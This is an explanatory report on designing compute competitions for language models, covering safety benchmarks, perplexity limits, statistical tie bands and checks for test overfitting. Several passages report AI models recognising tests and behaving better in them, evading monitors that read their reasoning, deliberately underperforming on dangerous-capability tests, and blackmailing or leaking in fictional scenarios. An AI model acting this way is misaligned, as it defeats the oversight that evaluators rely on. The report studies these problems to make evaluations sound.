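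The scoring formula can matter as much as what is being measured. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. Ren and colleagues measured calibration on MMLU with two common formulas. The Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, because it rewards correct answers as well as well-calibrated confidence. A formula that measures only the mismatch between confidence and accuracy had a 20.1% correlation.

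A safety benchmark that correlates highly with capability may still measure safety, since capable models may really cause fewer accidents. But it adds little to a ranking that already includes capability. If capability counts for 40% of a team's total and a closely correlated safety test for another 10%, the organiser has in effect raised the weight on capability to nearly 50%. A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark measures safety, because random scores would also have a low correlation with capability.

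In a later study of up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.76 between F1 on R-Judge and scores on MMLU. The correlation with MMLU was only 0.16 for specificity, the share of harmless records that a model correctly clears. The specificity correlation had been 0.85 among the first nine models they tested, which shows how misleading a small sample can be. More capable models tended to behave worse in fictional scenarios where they had the chance to blackmail somebody or leak information.

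Greater capability can also make a model more dangerous even if its behaviour stays the same. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives the example that people may judge GPT-5 less safe than GPT-2 because, unlike GPT-2, it could help design a weapon. An organiser therefore has to say which danger its safety score covers before deciding how much to reward a good score.

### AILuminate and the AI Safety Index

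MLCommons, a consortium of technology companies and researchers, developed AILuminate to grade how language models respond to hazardous requests. It publishes practice prompts but hides the ones used for grading, so developers can't train their models to refuse those prompts. An earlier version, 0.5, had problems that its developers thought could give a false sense of safety. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) reports that more than 100 researchers and engineers worked on fixing these problems for AILuminate, and that many more emerged in the following months.

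Even when test prompts are hidden, developers can train on requests like those in the practice set, and repeated testing would let them learn from their grades. The prompts also stay secret only if the people who have access to them don't share them. *AILuminate* (Mattson, Liang and Vanschoren, 2025) lists contributors from Nvidia, Meta and Google DeepMind. This doesn't show that any developer saw the hidden prompts, but a competition that awarded compute would have to keep entrants' staff from seeing them.

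The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on AI risk, takes a different approach. Its AI Safety Index asks experts to grade companies' safety practices in six areas, from current harms to governance. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gives nine companies these overall results, on a scale where 4.0 is an A:

| Company | Score | Grade |
|---|---|---|
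| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F |

A company can't raise its grade much by tuning its models to one set of prompts, because the index uses 37 indicators. But it could improve on the ten that concern information sharing by publishing more documents, without making its models safer. The extra documents might still be useful, since outsiders can hold a company to what it has published. The July 2026 edition found that the largest companies had weakened key safety commitments, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), so the index can detect at least some broken promises.

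The letter grades suggest more precision than the scores can support. A C+ corresponds to 2.3, and OpenAI lost the C+ it had in the previous edition by 0.02 points. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), the companies ranked fourth to eighth were within 0.19 points of each other. Comparisons over time are also rough, because the number of indicators for current harms rose from seven to nine between the two editions.

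There is no good evidence that AILuminate grades or the AI Safety Index affect money or access. The most direct route would be through customers. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) treated the grades as a matter of vendor governance, but that isn't evidence that any buyer changed supplier. Dangerous-capability tests have a clearer effect because developers use them when deciding on releases. For now, developers are therefore probably under more pressure to keep dangerous-capability scores low than to raise safety scores. An organiser who allocated compute based on AILuminate grades or the index would change the conditions under which people have used them so far.

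### Missing evidence and models that recognise a test

Most public information about a model's safety comes from its developer, which chooses what to test and what to publish. Some of the published results are weak evidence of safety. Ren and colleagues criticised Google DeepMind for presenting scores on the unambiguous questions in BBQ as a safety result. The benchmark's creators had included those questions as a comprehension check, and scores on them had a 76.8% correlation with capability.

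Other evidence isn't public. Anthropic says in one of its risk reports that it has redacted text that could help people misuse its models, as well as commercially sensitive text whose release wouldn't benefit the public enough to justify it. An internal team and some outsiders can see more. Both reasons for redacting are legitimate, but readers of the public version can't judge how much the missing parts matter. METR said in November 2026 that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much the company's AI progress was accelerating. Anthropic also redacted METR's own public assessment, removing most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

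Models can make a test less informative by behaving differently when they recognise it. According to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra (the safety document published with the model) reports more signs that the model recognises when it is being tested. In some tests the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of real conversations but recognises 80% of test conversations as tests and behaves perfectly in those. Its measured failure rate will be 0.2 × 2%, or 0.4%. New questions don't help if they look as much like a test as the old ones. The organiser needs test conversations that resemble real use, or evidence from real use. In a dangerous-capability test, a model that recognises the test could perform below its ability, even if the developer tried to elicit its best work.

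### The proposal to limit perplexity

In late 2026 the two leading American developers argued in public over how to measure capability in order to limit it. OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers use perplexity to inform shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns from a very large collection of writing. A lower perplexity means better prediction. It is calculated from the training loss, or log-loss, which is the average of −ln(p) over the words and word fragments the model has to predict, where p is the probability the model gave to each correct one. Perplexity is e raised to that loss, so a loss of 0.90 means a perplexity of about 2.5.

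On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, backed the measure. They wanted developers to agree on limits to AI's capability relative to people, and to pass each one only after showing adequate safeguards. Shared rules would stop cautious companies from falling behind. OpenAI said that it had paused work on its most capable models in September and that this had hurt its competitive position. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that the proposal didn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a developer that broke it.

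A perplexity limit, like a dangerous-capability test, gives developers an incentive to make their models look less capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never produces the letter Z could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite, because it assigns zero probability to any text containing that letter.

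A developer could do something similar on a smaller scale. Suppose a model's loss must be at least 0.90 and a new model's loss is 0.80. The developer could train the model to give one word in a hundred a probability about 22,000 times lower than it otherwise would. Since ln(22,000) is about 10, the loss on each of those words would rise by about 10, and the average loss would rise by about 0.10. The model would then comply with the limit, and a short round of further training could restore its full ability. Larsen and colleagues expect auditors to notice the crudest tricks by reading the training code and data, or by running their own training to recover hidden abilities. They think it would be harder to agree on what counts as cheating when a company has changed its training method for other reasons.

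Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published the company's own loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but argued that as the basis for a limit it is easy to game, misses much of what makes models capable, and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn from feedback on their work. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures Kaplan used for four OpenAI models. The scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which measures a finished model's general capability.

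| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Pachocki had recognised that pretraining loss misses later advances and proposed using it alongside other measurements. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much it misses. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as among the best open-weight models overall. If that ratio held at the leading companies, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov wasn't sure the ratio would hold there, especially once a limit gave developers a reason to put more effort into the later stages of training.

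Checking would have to be fast. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. A step of 0.05 between two limits would last more than two years at the earlier rate, but only about four months at the later one. OpenAI measures loss on its own private code and Anthropic uses different data, so outsiders can't compare the two companies' figures directly. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set.

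Kaplan would prefer to combine a capability score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade safety monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measures cover more of what people worry about. They also depend more on elicitation, because a developer can lower a finished model's score by withholding tools or attempts, while measuring loss requires neither. Kaplan proposes placing outside auditors inside the companies. This would address the weakness if the auditors can run their own tests. Larsen and colleagues still favour a perplexity limit as a first step, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance.

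### Gates, outside testers and penalties

If an organiser adds safety points to a total score, teams can make up for poor safety with greater skill. A team that loses five points for harmful answers can recover them by gaining five in mathematics. A pass-or-fail safety requirement prevents this. South Korea's removal of Naver Cloud shows that an organiser can enforce a pass-or-fail requirement against a strong entrant, although that requirement concerned independence, not safety.

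A safety gate needs a limit on attempts. Suppose a model passes if it fails on no more than 30 of 3,000 hidden prompts (1%). A model with a true failure rate of 1.2% would fail on 36 prompts on average, with a standard deviation of about 6, so it has about an 18% chance of passing by luck. With five tries on different prompts, best-of-N selection would raise its chance of passing at least once to 63%.

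Independent elicitation is the best remedy for dangerous-capability scores that are too low, but the testers need enough access to try what a determined user might. A commenter on *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a forum discussion of Anthropic's 2024 model, contrasted the apparently shallow access of the UK government's testers with Google DeepMind's practice of letting outside groups turn safety filters down or off. If a competition also rewards skill, an organiser that can't afford its own testers can instead require each team to use the same tools and at least as many attempts in the dangerous-capability tests as in the benchmarks where the team wants a high score.

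Adversarial testers, who invent new attacks as they learn about a model, can find failures that a fixed set of prompts misses. However, scores from different testers are hard to compare, because one team may face a more skilled attacker. This matters less for a gate than for a ranking, but the organiser should still give every team the same testers and the same number of hours. If testing continues after the award, the organiser also needs a way to act on the results, such as releasing the compute in monthly instalments.

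Penalties for concealing bad results have to be large. Suppose a team will lose 100 units of compute if it discloses a failed test, and has a 20% chance of being caught if it conceals the result. Concealment brings an expected gain of 0.8 × 100, or 80 units, and the penalty applies only 20% of the time, so it has to exceed 400 units to outweigh that gain. Cancelling the award wouldn't be enough, though excluding the team from later rounds might be. A large penalty also gives developers a reason not to look for problems, because a team that never runs a test has nothing to conceal. The organiser therefore has to specify the tests that every team must run. It can accept sensitive results in confidence, so that teams don't have to choose between publishing dangerous details and breaking the rules.

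The main objection to a gate is that it gives teams no reason to do better than the pass mark. If the limit is a 1% failure rate, a team gains nothing by reducing its rate from 0.9% to 0.5%. The organiser could lower the limit each round, but basing it on teams' latest results would give them a reason not to show how well they could do.

Repeated testing answers part of the objection. Under the same rule, a model with a true failure rate of 0.9% passes a single test about 75% of the time but has less than a 20% chance of passing six monthly tests in a row. A model with a rate of 0.5% has a better than 99% chance of passing all six. A team whose compute depends on every test therefore has a strong reason to keep its model's failure rate well below the limit. The rule is harsh on a team whose model fails 0.9% of the time, since that model does meet the standard. Instead of expelling the team,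 the organiser might suspend its compute until the model passes a fresh test.

Teams earn no further reward for improvement below about 0.5%, even with repeated tests. An organiser who wants more improvement could offer a separate grant for safety research and have reviewers judge the proposals, so that teams would have no safety score to optimise for.

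## Checking afterwards whether the scores were overfitted

Even an organiser that limits submissions, seals the test and registers every entry may still not know how much of the winning score came from fitting the test. It can learn more after the round closes by comparing public with private scores, retesting the entries on fresh items, checking that the new items are as hard as the old ones, and seeing which teams changed rank. Comparing public with private scores takes almost no extra work if the contest had a private test set.

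### Comparing public and private scores

If the organiser split the test items at random, the public and private sets differ in difficulty only by chance. If there are 3,000 public and 7,000 private items and a model answers 60% correctly, the gap between its two scores has a standard deviation of √(0.24/3,000 + 0.24/7,000), or about 1.1 percentage points. A gap of 1 point could therefore easily arise by chance, but a gap of 4 points hardly ever would if the model was tested only once.

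Some of this luck affects every team, because they all face the same split. If the public items happen to be slightly easier, everyone's public score will be higher. The organiser can allow for this by using each team's first submission as a baseline, since the team had received no feedback by then. Suppose a team's first submission scored 55% in public and 54% in private, and its last scored 63% and 60%. The gap grew from 1 point to 3, so about 2 of the 8 points the team gained in public came from fitting the public items or picking a lucky version.

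This check misses targeted training and any leak that covers both sets, because they raise the public and private scores together.

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* applied the check to 120 Kaggle contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. Entrants predicted answers for every test item but saw only their public scores until the end. In most of the 34 contests scored by percentage of correct answers, the average gap was within 2 points of zero and was negative about as often as positive, as one would expect from chance.

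Five contests had larger gaps. In one, the organisers hadn't properly randomised how they split the items. The other four had very little independent data. One had 90 public items, two had private sets of 100 and 209 items, and one had about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people.

The researchers also looked separately at the top 10% of entries, which had probably adapted most to the public items. In an insurance contest with 24,532 submissions, these entries scored about 1 point higher on the public items than on the private ones. In a speech-recognition contest, they scored slightly higher on the private items. A stricter statistical test did find traces of overfitting. In the four busiest contests, gaps between public and private scores that were too large to be explained by chance were most common among the top entries and least common among first submissions.

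The effects were still small. The busiest contest drew 35,247 submissions on about 249,000 public items. On a yes-or-no test of that size, that many submissions would have been enough for a majority-vote attack to gain about 12 points, yet the contest's public and private scores matched closely. The researchers suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum to protect against adaptive overfitting. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a review of 15 years of the site's contests, also found that public and private scores generally move together, though with considerable variation.

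### Retesting on a fresh test set

If the contest had no private set, or if answers may have leaked, the organiser needs new items. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, divided the resulting change in a model's score into three parts:

**fall in score = gain from adapting to the old items + difference in difficulty + chance**

A large test makes the third part small, but researchers can't separate the first two using only one model's scores. Recht and colleagues therefore retested many models on two image-recognition benchmarks that developers had been using for almost ten years.

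To rebuild the ImageNet test, the researchers collected photos from the same website as the originals and from a similar period. They paid online workers to select the photos that showed a given object, as ImageNet's creators had done. They then assembled 10,000 photos that workers had selected about as often as the originals.

| Model | Old test | New test | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
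| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but the models' ranking hardly changed. Each point of difference between two models on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one. Adaptive overfitting should have made later models' gains smaller on the new test, because their developers had more opportunity to fit the old images. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of much smaller images, accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points, and each point of difference on the old test corresponded to about 1.7 on the new one.

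The more likely explanation is that the new images were harder. In the first version of the new test, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the old test. When Recht and colleagues instead used the photos that workers selected most often, it was 2.1 points higher. They had checked the labels in both versions. This seemingly minor choice of photos moved the scores by about 14 points, and an organiser who had run only the first version might have accused the whole field of overfitting.

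Recht and colleagues couldn't rule out that every model had gained roughly the same amount from adapting to the old images. That would inflate the published scores but leave the ranking intact, so an award based on rank would still go to the right entrant.

### How a harder test can mislead

A harder test can also change the ranking even when nobody has overfitted. For example, the old test might have 60% easy questions and 40% hard ones, while the fresh test has 40% easy and 60% hard.

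| | Correct on easy questions | Correct on hard questions | Old score | Fresh score | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 40% | 73% | 62% | 11 points |
| Model B | 85% | 50% | 71% | 64% | 7 points |

A falls further than B and loses first place, even though each model does exactly as well as before on both easy and hard questions. The organiser could mistake A's larger fall for overfitting, but would discover that performance hadn't changed by comparing old and new scores separately for easy and hard questions. If A had overfitted the old test, its score would have fallen in at least one of the groups.

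Avoiding the problem from the start is simpler. The organiser can write twice as many items as it needs and keep a random half sealed until the retest, so that the two halves differ only by chance. Recht and colleagues would have preferred to use such a hidden half, but knew of none for either benchmark.

### Checking that the new items match the old ones

An organiser who has to write new items later can test whether they are equally hard. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, did this for GSM8k, a widely used set of school arithmetic problems that OpenAI released in 2021. The researchers, at the data company Scale AI, had people write a matching set of 1,205 problems, called GSM1k, without help from language models. They compared the two sets in several ways:

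- They showed people four old problems and one new one and asked them to find the new one. People succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.
- They gave people 15 minutes to solve as many problems as possible. The average was 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones, so the new set may be slightly easier.
- They tested GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predated GSM8k. Both models did about equally well on the two sets.

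Some of the other models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems. For a model that solves 80% of the problems, with about 1,200 in each set, the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. Luck therefore can't explain a fall of 8 points, even in the worst of dozens of models. The Phi and Mistral families also did worse on the new problems at almost every model size, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

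Many lesser-known models near the top of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by Hugging Face, did substantially worse on GSM1k than on GSM8k. This is the most relevant result for an allocation competition. Zhang and colleagues took it as evidence that the models' developers had mainly pursued the GSM8k score. Some of the drop would be expected anyway, since the top of any ranking contains a disproportionate number of lucky scores.

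Leakage explains only part of the drop in scores. Scores tended to drop further for models that assigned a higher probability to the old problems, a sign that those problems may have been in their training data. The rank correlation was 0.36. But Math-Shepherd, which had one of the largest drops, assigned the old problems a fairly low probability. The Llemma models' scores hardly dropped, even though their developers had found a few GSM8k problems in the training data. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers had trained on similar problems or used benchmark scores to choose which version to release.

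The leading models of the time, including GPT, Claude and Gemini, did about as well on the new problems as on the old ones. Zhang and colleagues think such models reason well enough to solve new problems even if they have seen the old ones. Among Mistral's models, for instance, only the largest showed no sign of overfitting, and the company seems unlikely to have kept the test problems out of the training data for just that model.

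This result is weak evidence about harder tests. Zhang and colleagues ran the models between April and July 2024, when the best ones already scored above 95% on GSM8k. A model that can solve 95% of new problems can gain at most 5 points from having the answers to old ones, while a model that can solve only half could gain up to 50. In 2026, Epoch AI compared results on FrontierMath problems that OpenAI could see with results on those it couldn't. This comparison covered more recent models and much harder mathematics, but it included too few problems to detect a modest advantage.

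### Looking for shifts in rank

An organiser that awards compute by rank has to know whether any team crossed the cutoff because its score was inflated. Changes in rank are a noisy sign of this. If 50 teams are spaced 0.1 points apart, a team that loses 1 point by chance falls about ten places, so the Kaggle researchers analysed scores instead of ranks. An organiser should give most weight to changes in order between teams whose scores were too far apart to share a tie band.

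The LLM Efficiency Challenge, held at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2023, shows how hard a large reshuffle of the rankings can be to interpret. Teams had 24 hours on a single GPU to fine-tune (further train) an open language model. They could practise on a published set of tasks for three months. The ten best teams in each of two tracks, one for each type of GPU, then took a second test on tasks the organisers had kept secret until entries closed.

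In *NeurIPS 2023 LLM Efficiency Fine-tuning Competition*, Saroufim, Perlitz and colleagues (2025) found almost no correlation between entries' scores on the published tasks and their scores on the secret ones (0.18 in one track and −0.08 in the other). Some entries did no better than guessing on some of the secret tasks, and the winners did not have the highest scores on the published ones.

Saroufim and colleagues, who helped run the contest, offer two explanations. Teams may have overfitted to the published tasks, or the secret tasks may have tested different skills. The correlations can't settle the matter, and they also exaggerate the disagreement between the tests:

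- Only ten teams per track took both tests. With so few, an observed correlation of 0.18 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.7.
- The finalists had all done well on the first test, so their scores on it were similar. If the correlation across all entrants were 0.7, it would be only about 0.37 among the top tenth.
- The first test had just 600 questions, so luck accounted for some of the differences between finalists.

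Scoring errors can also change a team's rank. One entrant ranked lower in the secret stage than in the open one, and partly blamed missing values in some of its results, according to *The nextAI Solution to the NeurIPS 2023 LLM Efficiency Challenge* (2026). Organisers should rule out such errors before suspecting overfitting.

The next table sets out how an organiser might read the results of a retest.

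| Scores on the fresh test | Ranks | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| About the same | About the same | Little overfitting or leakage, though targeted training may remain |
| Everyone falls by a similar amount | About the same | Harder items, or equal inflation |
| Small rises and falls | Close teams change places | Chance |
| A few teams fall much further | Those teams drop | Overfitting or leakage, if the new items match the old ones in difficulty and content |

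Only the last result gives the organiser a reason to reconsider an award. Even then, the retest shows that a score was too high, but not that the team broke a rule.

### AI agents that mark their own work

AI agents can produce and compare far more versions of a model than people can, so they might overfit more. *MLE-bench* (2024) tests agents on 75 past Kaggle contests. An agent typically trains several models, evaluates them on validation data it has set aside, and submits the one that scores best. The benchmark then scores that model on separate test data and determines whether it would have won a medal.

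*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents in earlier experiments would have won medals in 9 to 13 percentage points more of their attempts if they could have chosen their final model by its test score. This figure overstates the damage from overfitting, because choosing by test score also selects models that were lucky on the test. But agents' test results had also declined during long runs while their validation scores kept improving.

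Hambardzumyan and colleagues, some of whom had worked on those experiments, repeated the comparison in 2026 with agents based on Google's Gemini 3, using 30 of the contests. In one condition, the agents split the data and reported their own scores. In the other, a separate program scored every model on the same hidden items, and scores on a second hidden set determined which model to submit. The figures are the average percentage of other entrants that the agents would have beaten.

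| Who scored the models | After 3 hours | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agents themselves | 43.4% | 56.8% | 56.3% |
| A separate program, on fixed hidden items | 59.9% | 71.8% | 76.0% |

Agents that scored their own models made no progress after the first day, while the others kept improving. Hambardzumyan and colleagues argue that the earlier problem was unreliable scoring, not memorisation. Some models had looked good because of a lucky split of the data, and others because a bug gave them a perfect score. To support this, they compared choosing the final model on the hidden items that had guided the agents with choosing it on the unused set. The choice made little difference, but it should have mattered a great deal if the agents had overfitted to the first set.

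The second condition changed several things at once, so the experiment doesn't show which helped most. Hambardzumyan and colleagues expect that true overfitting could become a problem as agents get more compute. For now, an organiser can prevent much of the damage by scoring every entry itself and ignoring the results that entrants report.

### Why similar models are harder to overfit

The Kaggle and ImageNet results show much less overfitting than the worst-case theory allows. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) suggest that one reason is that models tend to get the same items wrong.

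Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet models and found that, on average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been 62%. For example, two models that are each right on 75% of images, with unrelated errors, would both be right on about 56% and both wrong on about 6%. All 66 models were right on 27.8% of the images, and all were wrong on 4.7%.

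Chance also affects similar models' scores in much the same way, so best-of-N selection adds less to them. On a test of 10,000 items, picking the top scorer from 1,000 equally good models adds about 1.4 points if their errors are independent, but about 0.9 points if pairs of models match on 85% of items. In another experiment, an automated search for better models on CIFAR-10 produced versions that matched on about 97.5% of items. At that level, picking the best of 1,000 would add about 0.4 points.

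Mania and colleagues also calculated how many models an organiser could test on ImageNet's 50,000 images and still have a 95% chance that every score is within 1 point of its true value. If the models are fixed in advance, the standard calculation gives about 257,000, and accounting for the models' similarity raises that about fourfold. They proved a similar result for entrants who adapt to feedback, but it depends on how similar all the models those entrants might have submitted would be.

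This protection depends on entries being similar, as they usually are when people build models in the ordinary way. An entrant can get around it by submitting deliberately varied entries, as in the majority-vote attack. Similarity also gives no protection against leaked answers.

### What separates the good results from the bad

| Study | Items that guided entrants | Access to the answers | Result |
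|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle | Usually thousands or more | Hidden | Small gaps in most contests |
| ImageNet | 50,000 | Public, but developers trained on a separate set | Lower scores, similar ranks |
| GSM1k | Over 1,000 | On the public internet | Falls of up to 8 points in some models |
| LLM Efficiency Challenge | 600 scored, from published tasks | Public | Little relation between the two tests |
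| MLE-bench | Data that the agent set aside | Held by the agent | No progress after the first day |

The number of submissions doesn't distinguish the tests that showed little overfitting from those that showed more, since the Kaggle contests each had at least 1,000 submissions and one had more than 35,000. Test size matters more, and most of the Kaggle contests with large score gaps had little independent data. But a larger test wouldn't have protected GSM8k, because its questions could have leaked into training data just as easily.

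The clearest difference is that ImageNet developers trained on a fixed set of images that excluded the test, while developers of language models collect text from all over the internet, which can include the test answers. Most of the evidence that heavy reuse of a test does little harm comes from models trained on fixed datasets like ImageNet's. It supports giving generous feedback on a test whose answers stay hidden, but gives little reason to trust a test whose answers are public.

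The similarity of entries may matter too, but none of the three studies with worse results measured it. When most teams in a contest fine-tune the same few open models, their errors will probably overlap more than if each team trained a model from scratch.

### Whether higher stakes make overfitting worse

None of these studies isolates the effect of stakes. In the Kaggle data, almost all the contests with large gaps were ones teachers ran for their classes, not the featured contests, most of which offered prize money. The class contests may also have had smaller tests and less quality control, so this pattern doesn't establish that prize money does no harm.

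Kaggle also awards its prizes by private score. An entrant who overfits to the public items gains nothing and may submit a worse model, so a larger prize gives entrants more reason to avoid overfitting. When public scores decide the award, a larger prize encourages overfitting instead. The Kaggle results therefore support using a private test to allocate compute, but provide little evidence about what would happen without one.

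An organiser could measure the effect directly by randomly assigning 50 similar teams to two tracks with the same test and submission limits but different prizes, then comparing how far public scores exceeded private ones in each track. If the gap varied between teams with a standard deviation of 1 point, the experiment would have about an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.8 points between the tracks. To study awards based on public scores, the organiser would have to use those scores to decide the awards in both tracks, which might send some of the compute to the wrong teams.

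### Giving every model the same practice

Even a fresh test set can fail to reveal that a model was trained specifically for the task being tested. In 2024, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt proposed adjusting for this by giving every model the same training on examples of the task before comparing scores. Models already trained on the task gain little from this, so the others can catch up.

Suppose model A scores 70% on a banking test and model B scores 64%. After both get the same practice, A scores 71% and B scores 72%. A's original lead therefore came from familiarity with the task, and B is at least as good once both have practised. If A still led by 6 points, its original lead would be less likely to have come from extra practice. South Korea's ministry could have used a comparison like this to examine how much of Motif's lead on the Artificial Analysis index came from the data it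 had bought.

*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports that comparisons on reasoning tasks are very sensitive to which practice examples the organiser chooses. Some benchmarks come with official training examples, but these may not resemble the test. For example, MMLU's training data focuses on reading comprehension, while the test covers general knowledge. In specialised fields such as medicine, experts would have to write new examples, which is expensive. The paper proposes a version of the check that uses reinforcement learning and needs no separate training set.

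The organiser also needs permission and enough compute to train every entrant's model. A model that had months of targeted training may keep part of its advantage even after its rivals get a short period of practice. If a developer trained its model on the actual test questions, giving rivals practice on other questions won't cancel the benefit.

Equal practice also turns the score into an estimate of how good a model could become at a task, which suits a programme that funds further development. A government that wants a banking assistant it can use immediately may care more about the original scores, since model A is better at the job until somebody trains model B.

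## A worked plan for a compute competition

Suppose a ministry has 1 million GPU-hours to give to six teams that are building general-purpose language models. It holds two rounds, six months apart. Round one has three awards of 120,000 GPU-hours each, and round two has two awards of 300,000. The remaining 40,000 hours cover test runs and mistakes. The ministry, the teams and their scores are all invented.

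### Choices, reasons and warning signs

| Decision | Choice | Reason | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of awards | Equal within a round | A bigger lead earns nothing extra | Strong teams stay away |
| Entry to round two | Open to unfunded teams | A wrong result in round one isn't final | Only funded teams enter |
| Score | Half reasoning and coding, half the national language | Both matter to the ministry | High scorers disappoint users |
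| Safety and independence | Gates | Teams can't offset a failure with points | Many teams pass by a tiny margin |
| Feedback | Two practice tests, no public leaderboard | Little chance to fit the items | Practice and final scores disagree widely |
| Test setup | One published setup, with a rehearsal | Settings can change a score greatly | A team does much better with its own setup |
| Custody | An outside body writes and runs the test | No entrant sees the items | Test items appear online |
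| Ties | A draw | The test can't separate the teams | Draws decide most awards |
| Audit | A retest on held-back items | It exposes leaked questions | All the scores shift unevenly |

The plan includes a rehearsal because a model can fail for reasons unrelated to its ability. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small video games that come without instructions. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the company's GPT-5.6 did far better once it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense a long history. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with an adapter that carried its reasoning from move to move, but 70.3% in the organisers' standard setup. Claude Fable 5.2 led in the standard setup with 81.2%. A team that discovers such a problem in rehearsal can ask the ministry to change the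 setup for everyone before the real test.

### How many items the test needs

All six models answer the same items, so the ministry can compare them item by item. Where two models are both right or both wrong, the item adds nothing to the difference between their scores. If they disagree in correctness on 10% of 4,000 items, the standard error of the difference is about:

**√(0.10 / 4,000) = 0.005, or 0.5 points**

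A gap of less than two standard errors, or about 1 point, counts as a tie. The standard error comes from a paired comparison of the two models' scores on each item, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends. If the ministry treated the scores as coming from separate tests, the standard error of the gap between two models near 70% would be about 1 point, and the ministry would need almost 17,000 items to reduce it to half a point.

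The 1-point limit is right for one pair of teams chosen in advance, but six teams make 15 pairs. Even if all six were equally good, the chance that at least one pair differed by more than 1 point would be over one in three. A simple correction is to divide the usual 5% error rate by 15. Two teams then need a gap of 2.94 standard errors, instead of 1.96, to count as different, which widens the tie band to about 1.5 points.

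Related items, such as several questions about one document, make a model's score more uncertain still. Miller measured the effect on three benchmarks. Allowing for related questions multiplied the standard error of a model's score by 1.10 on RACE-H, a reading test with about three questions per passage, and by 3.05 on DROP, which has about 16. On MGSM, which contains the same mathematics problems in several languages, the factor was 1.88.

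For groups of equal size, the factor is:

**√(1 + (m − 1) × ρ)**

Here m is the number of items in a group and ρ is the correlation between results within it. In a comparison of two teams, these results are the differences between their scores on each item. The ministry's test has groups of four, and the example assumes a correlation of 0.3, so the factor is √1.9, or 1.38. The standard error rises to 0.69 points and the tie band to about 2 points.

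| Comparison | Standard error, 4,000 items | Tie band | Items needed to detect a true 2-point lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pair, unrelated items | 0.50 points | 1.0 point | 2,000 |
| 15 pairs, unrelated items | 0.50 | 1.5 | 3,600 |
| 15 pairs, groups of four | 0.69 | 2.0 | 6,800 |
| 15 pairs, as grouped as DROP | 1.53 | 4.5 | 33,000 |

The last column gives the sample size needed for an 80% chance of detecting the lead, using Miller's formula. These sample sizes are larger than the tie bands might suggest, because a team that really is 2 points better has only an even chance of showing a gap of more than 2 points. With 4,000 items in groups of four, the ministry can reliably detect only leads of about 2.6 points or more.

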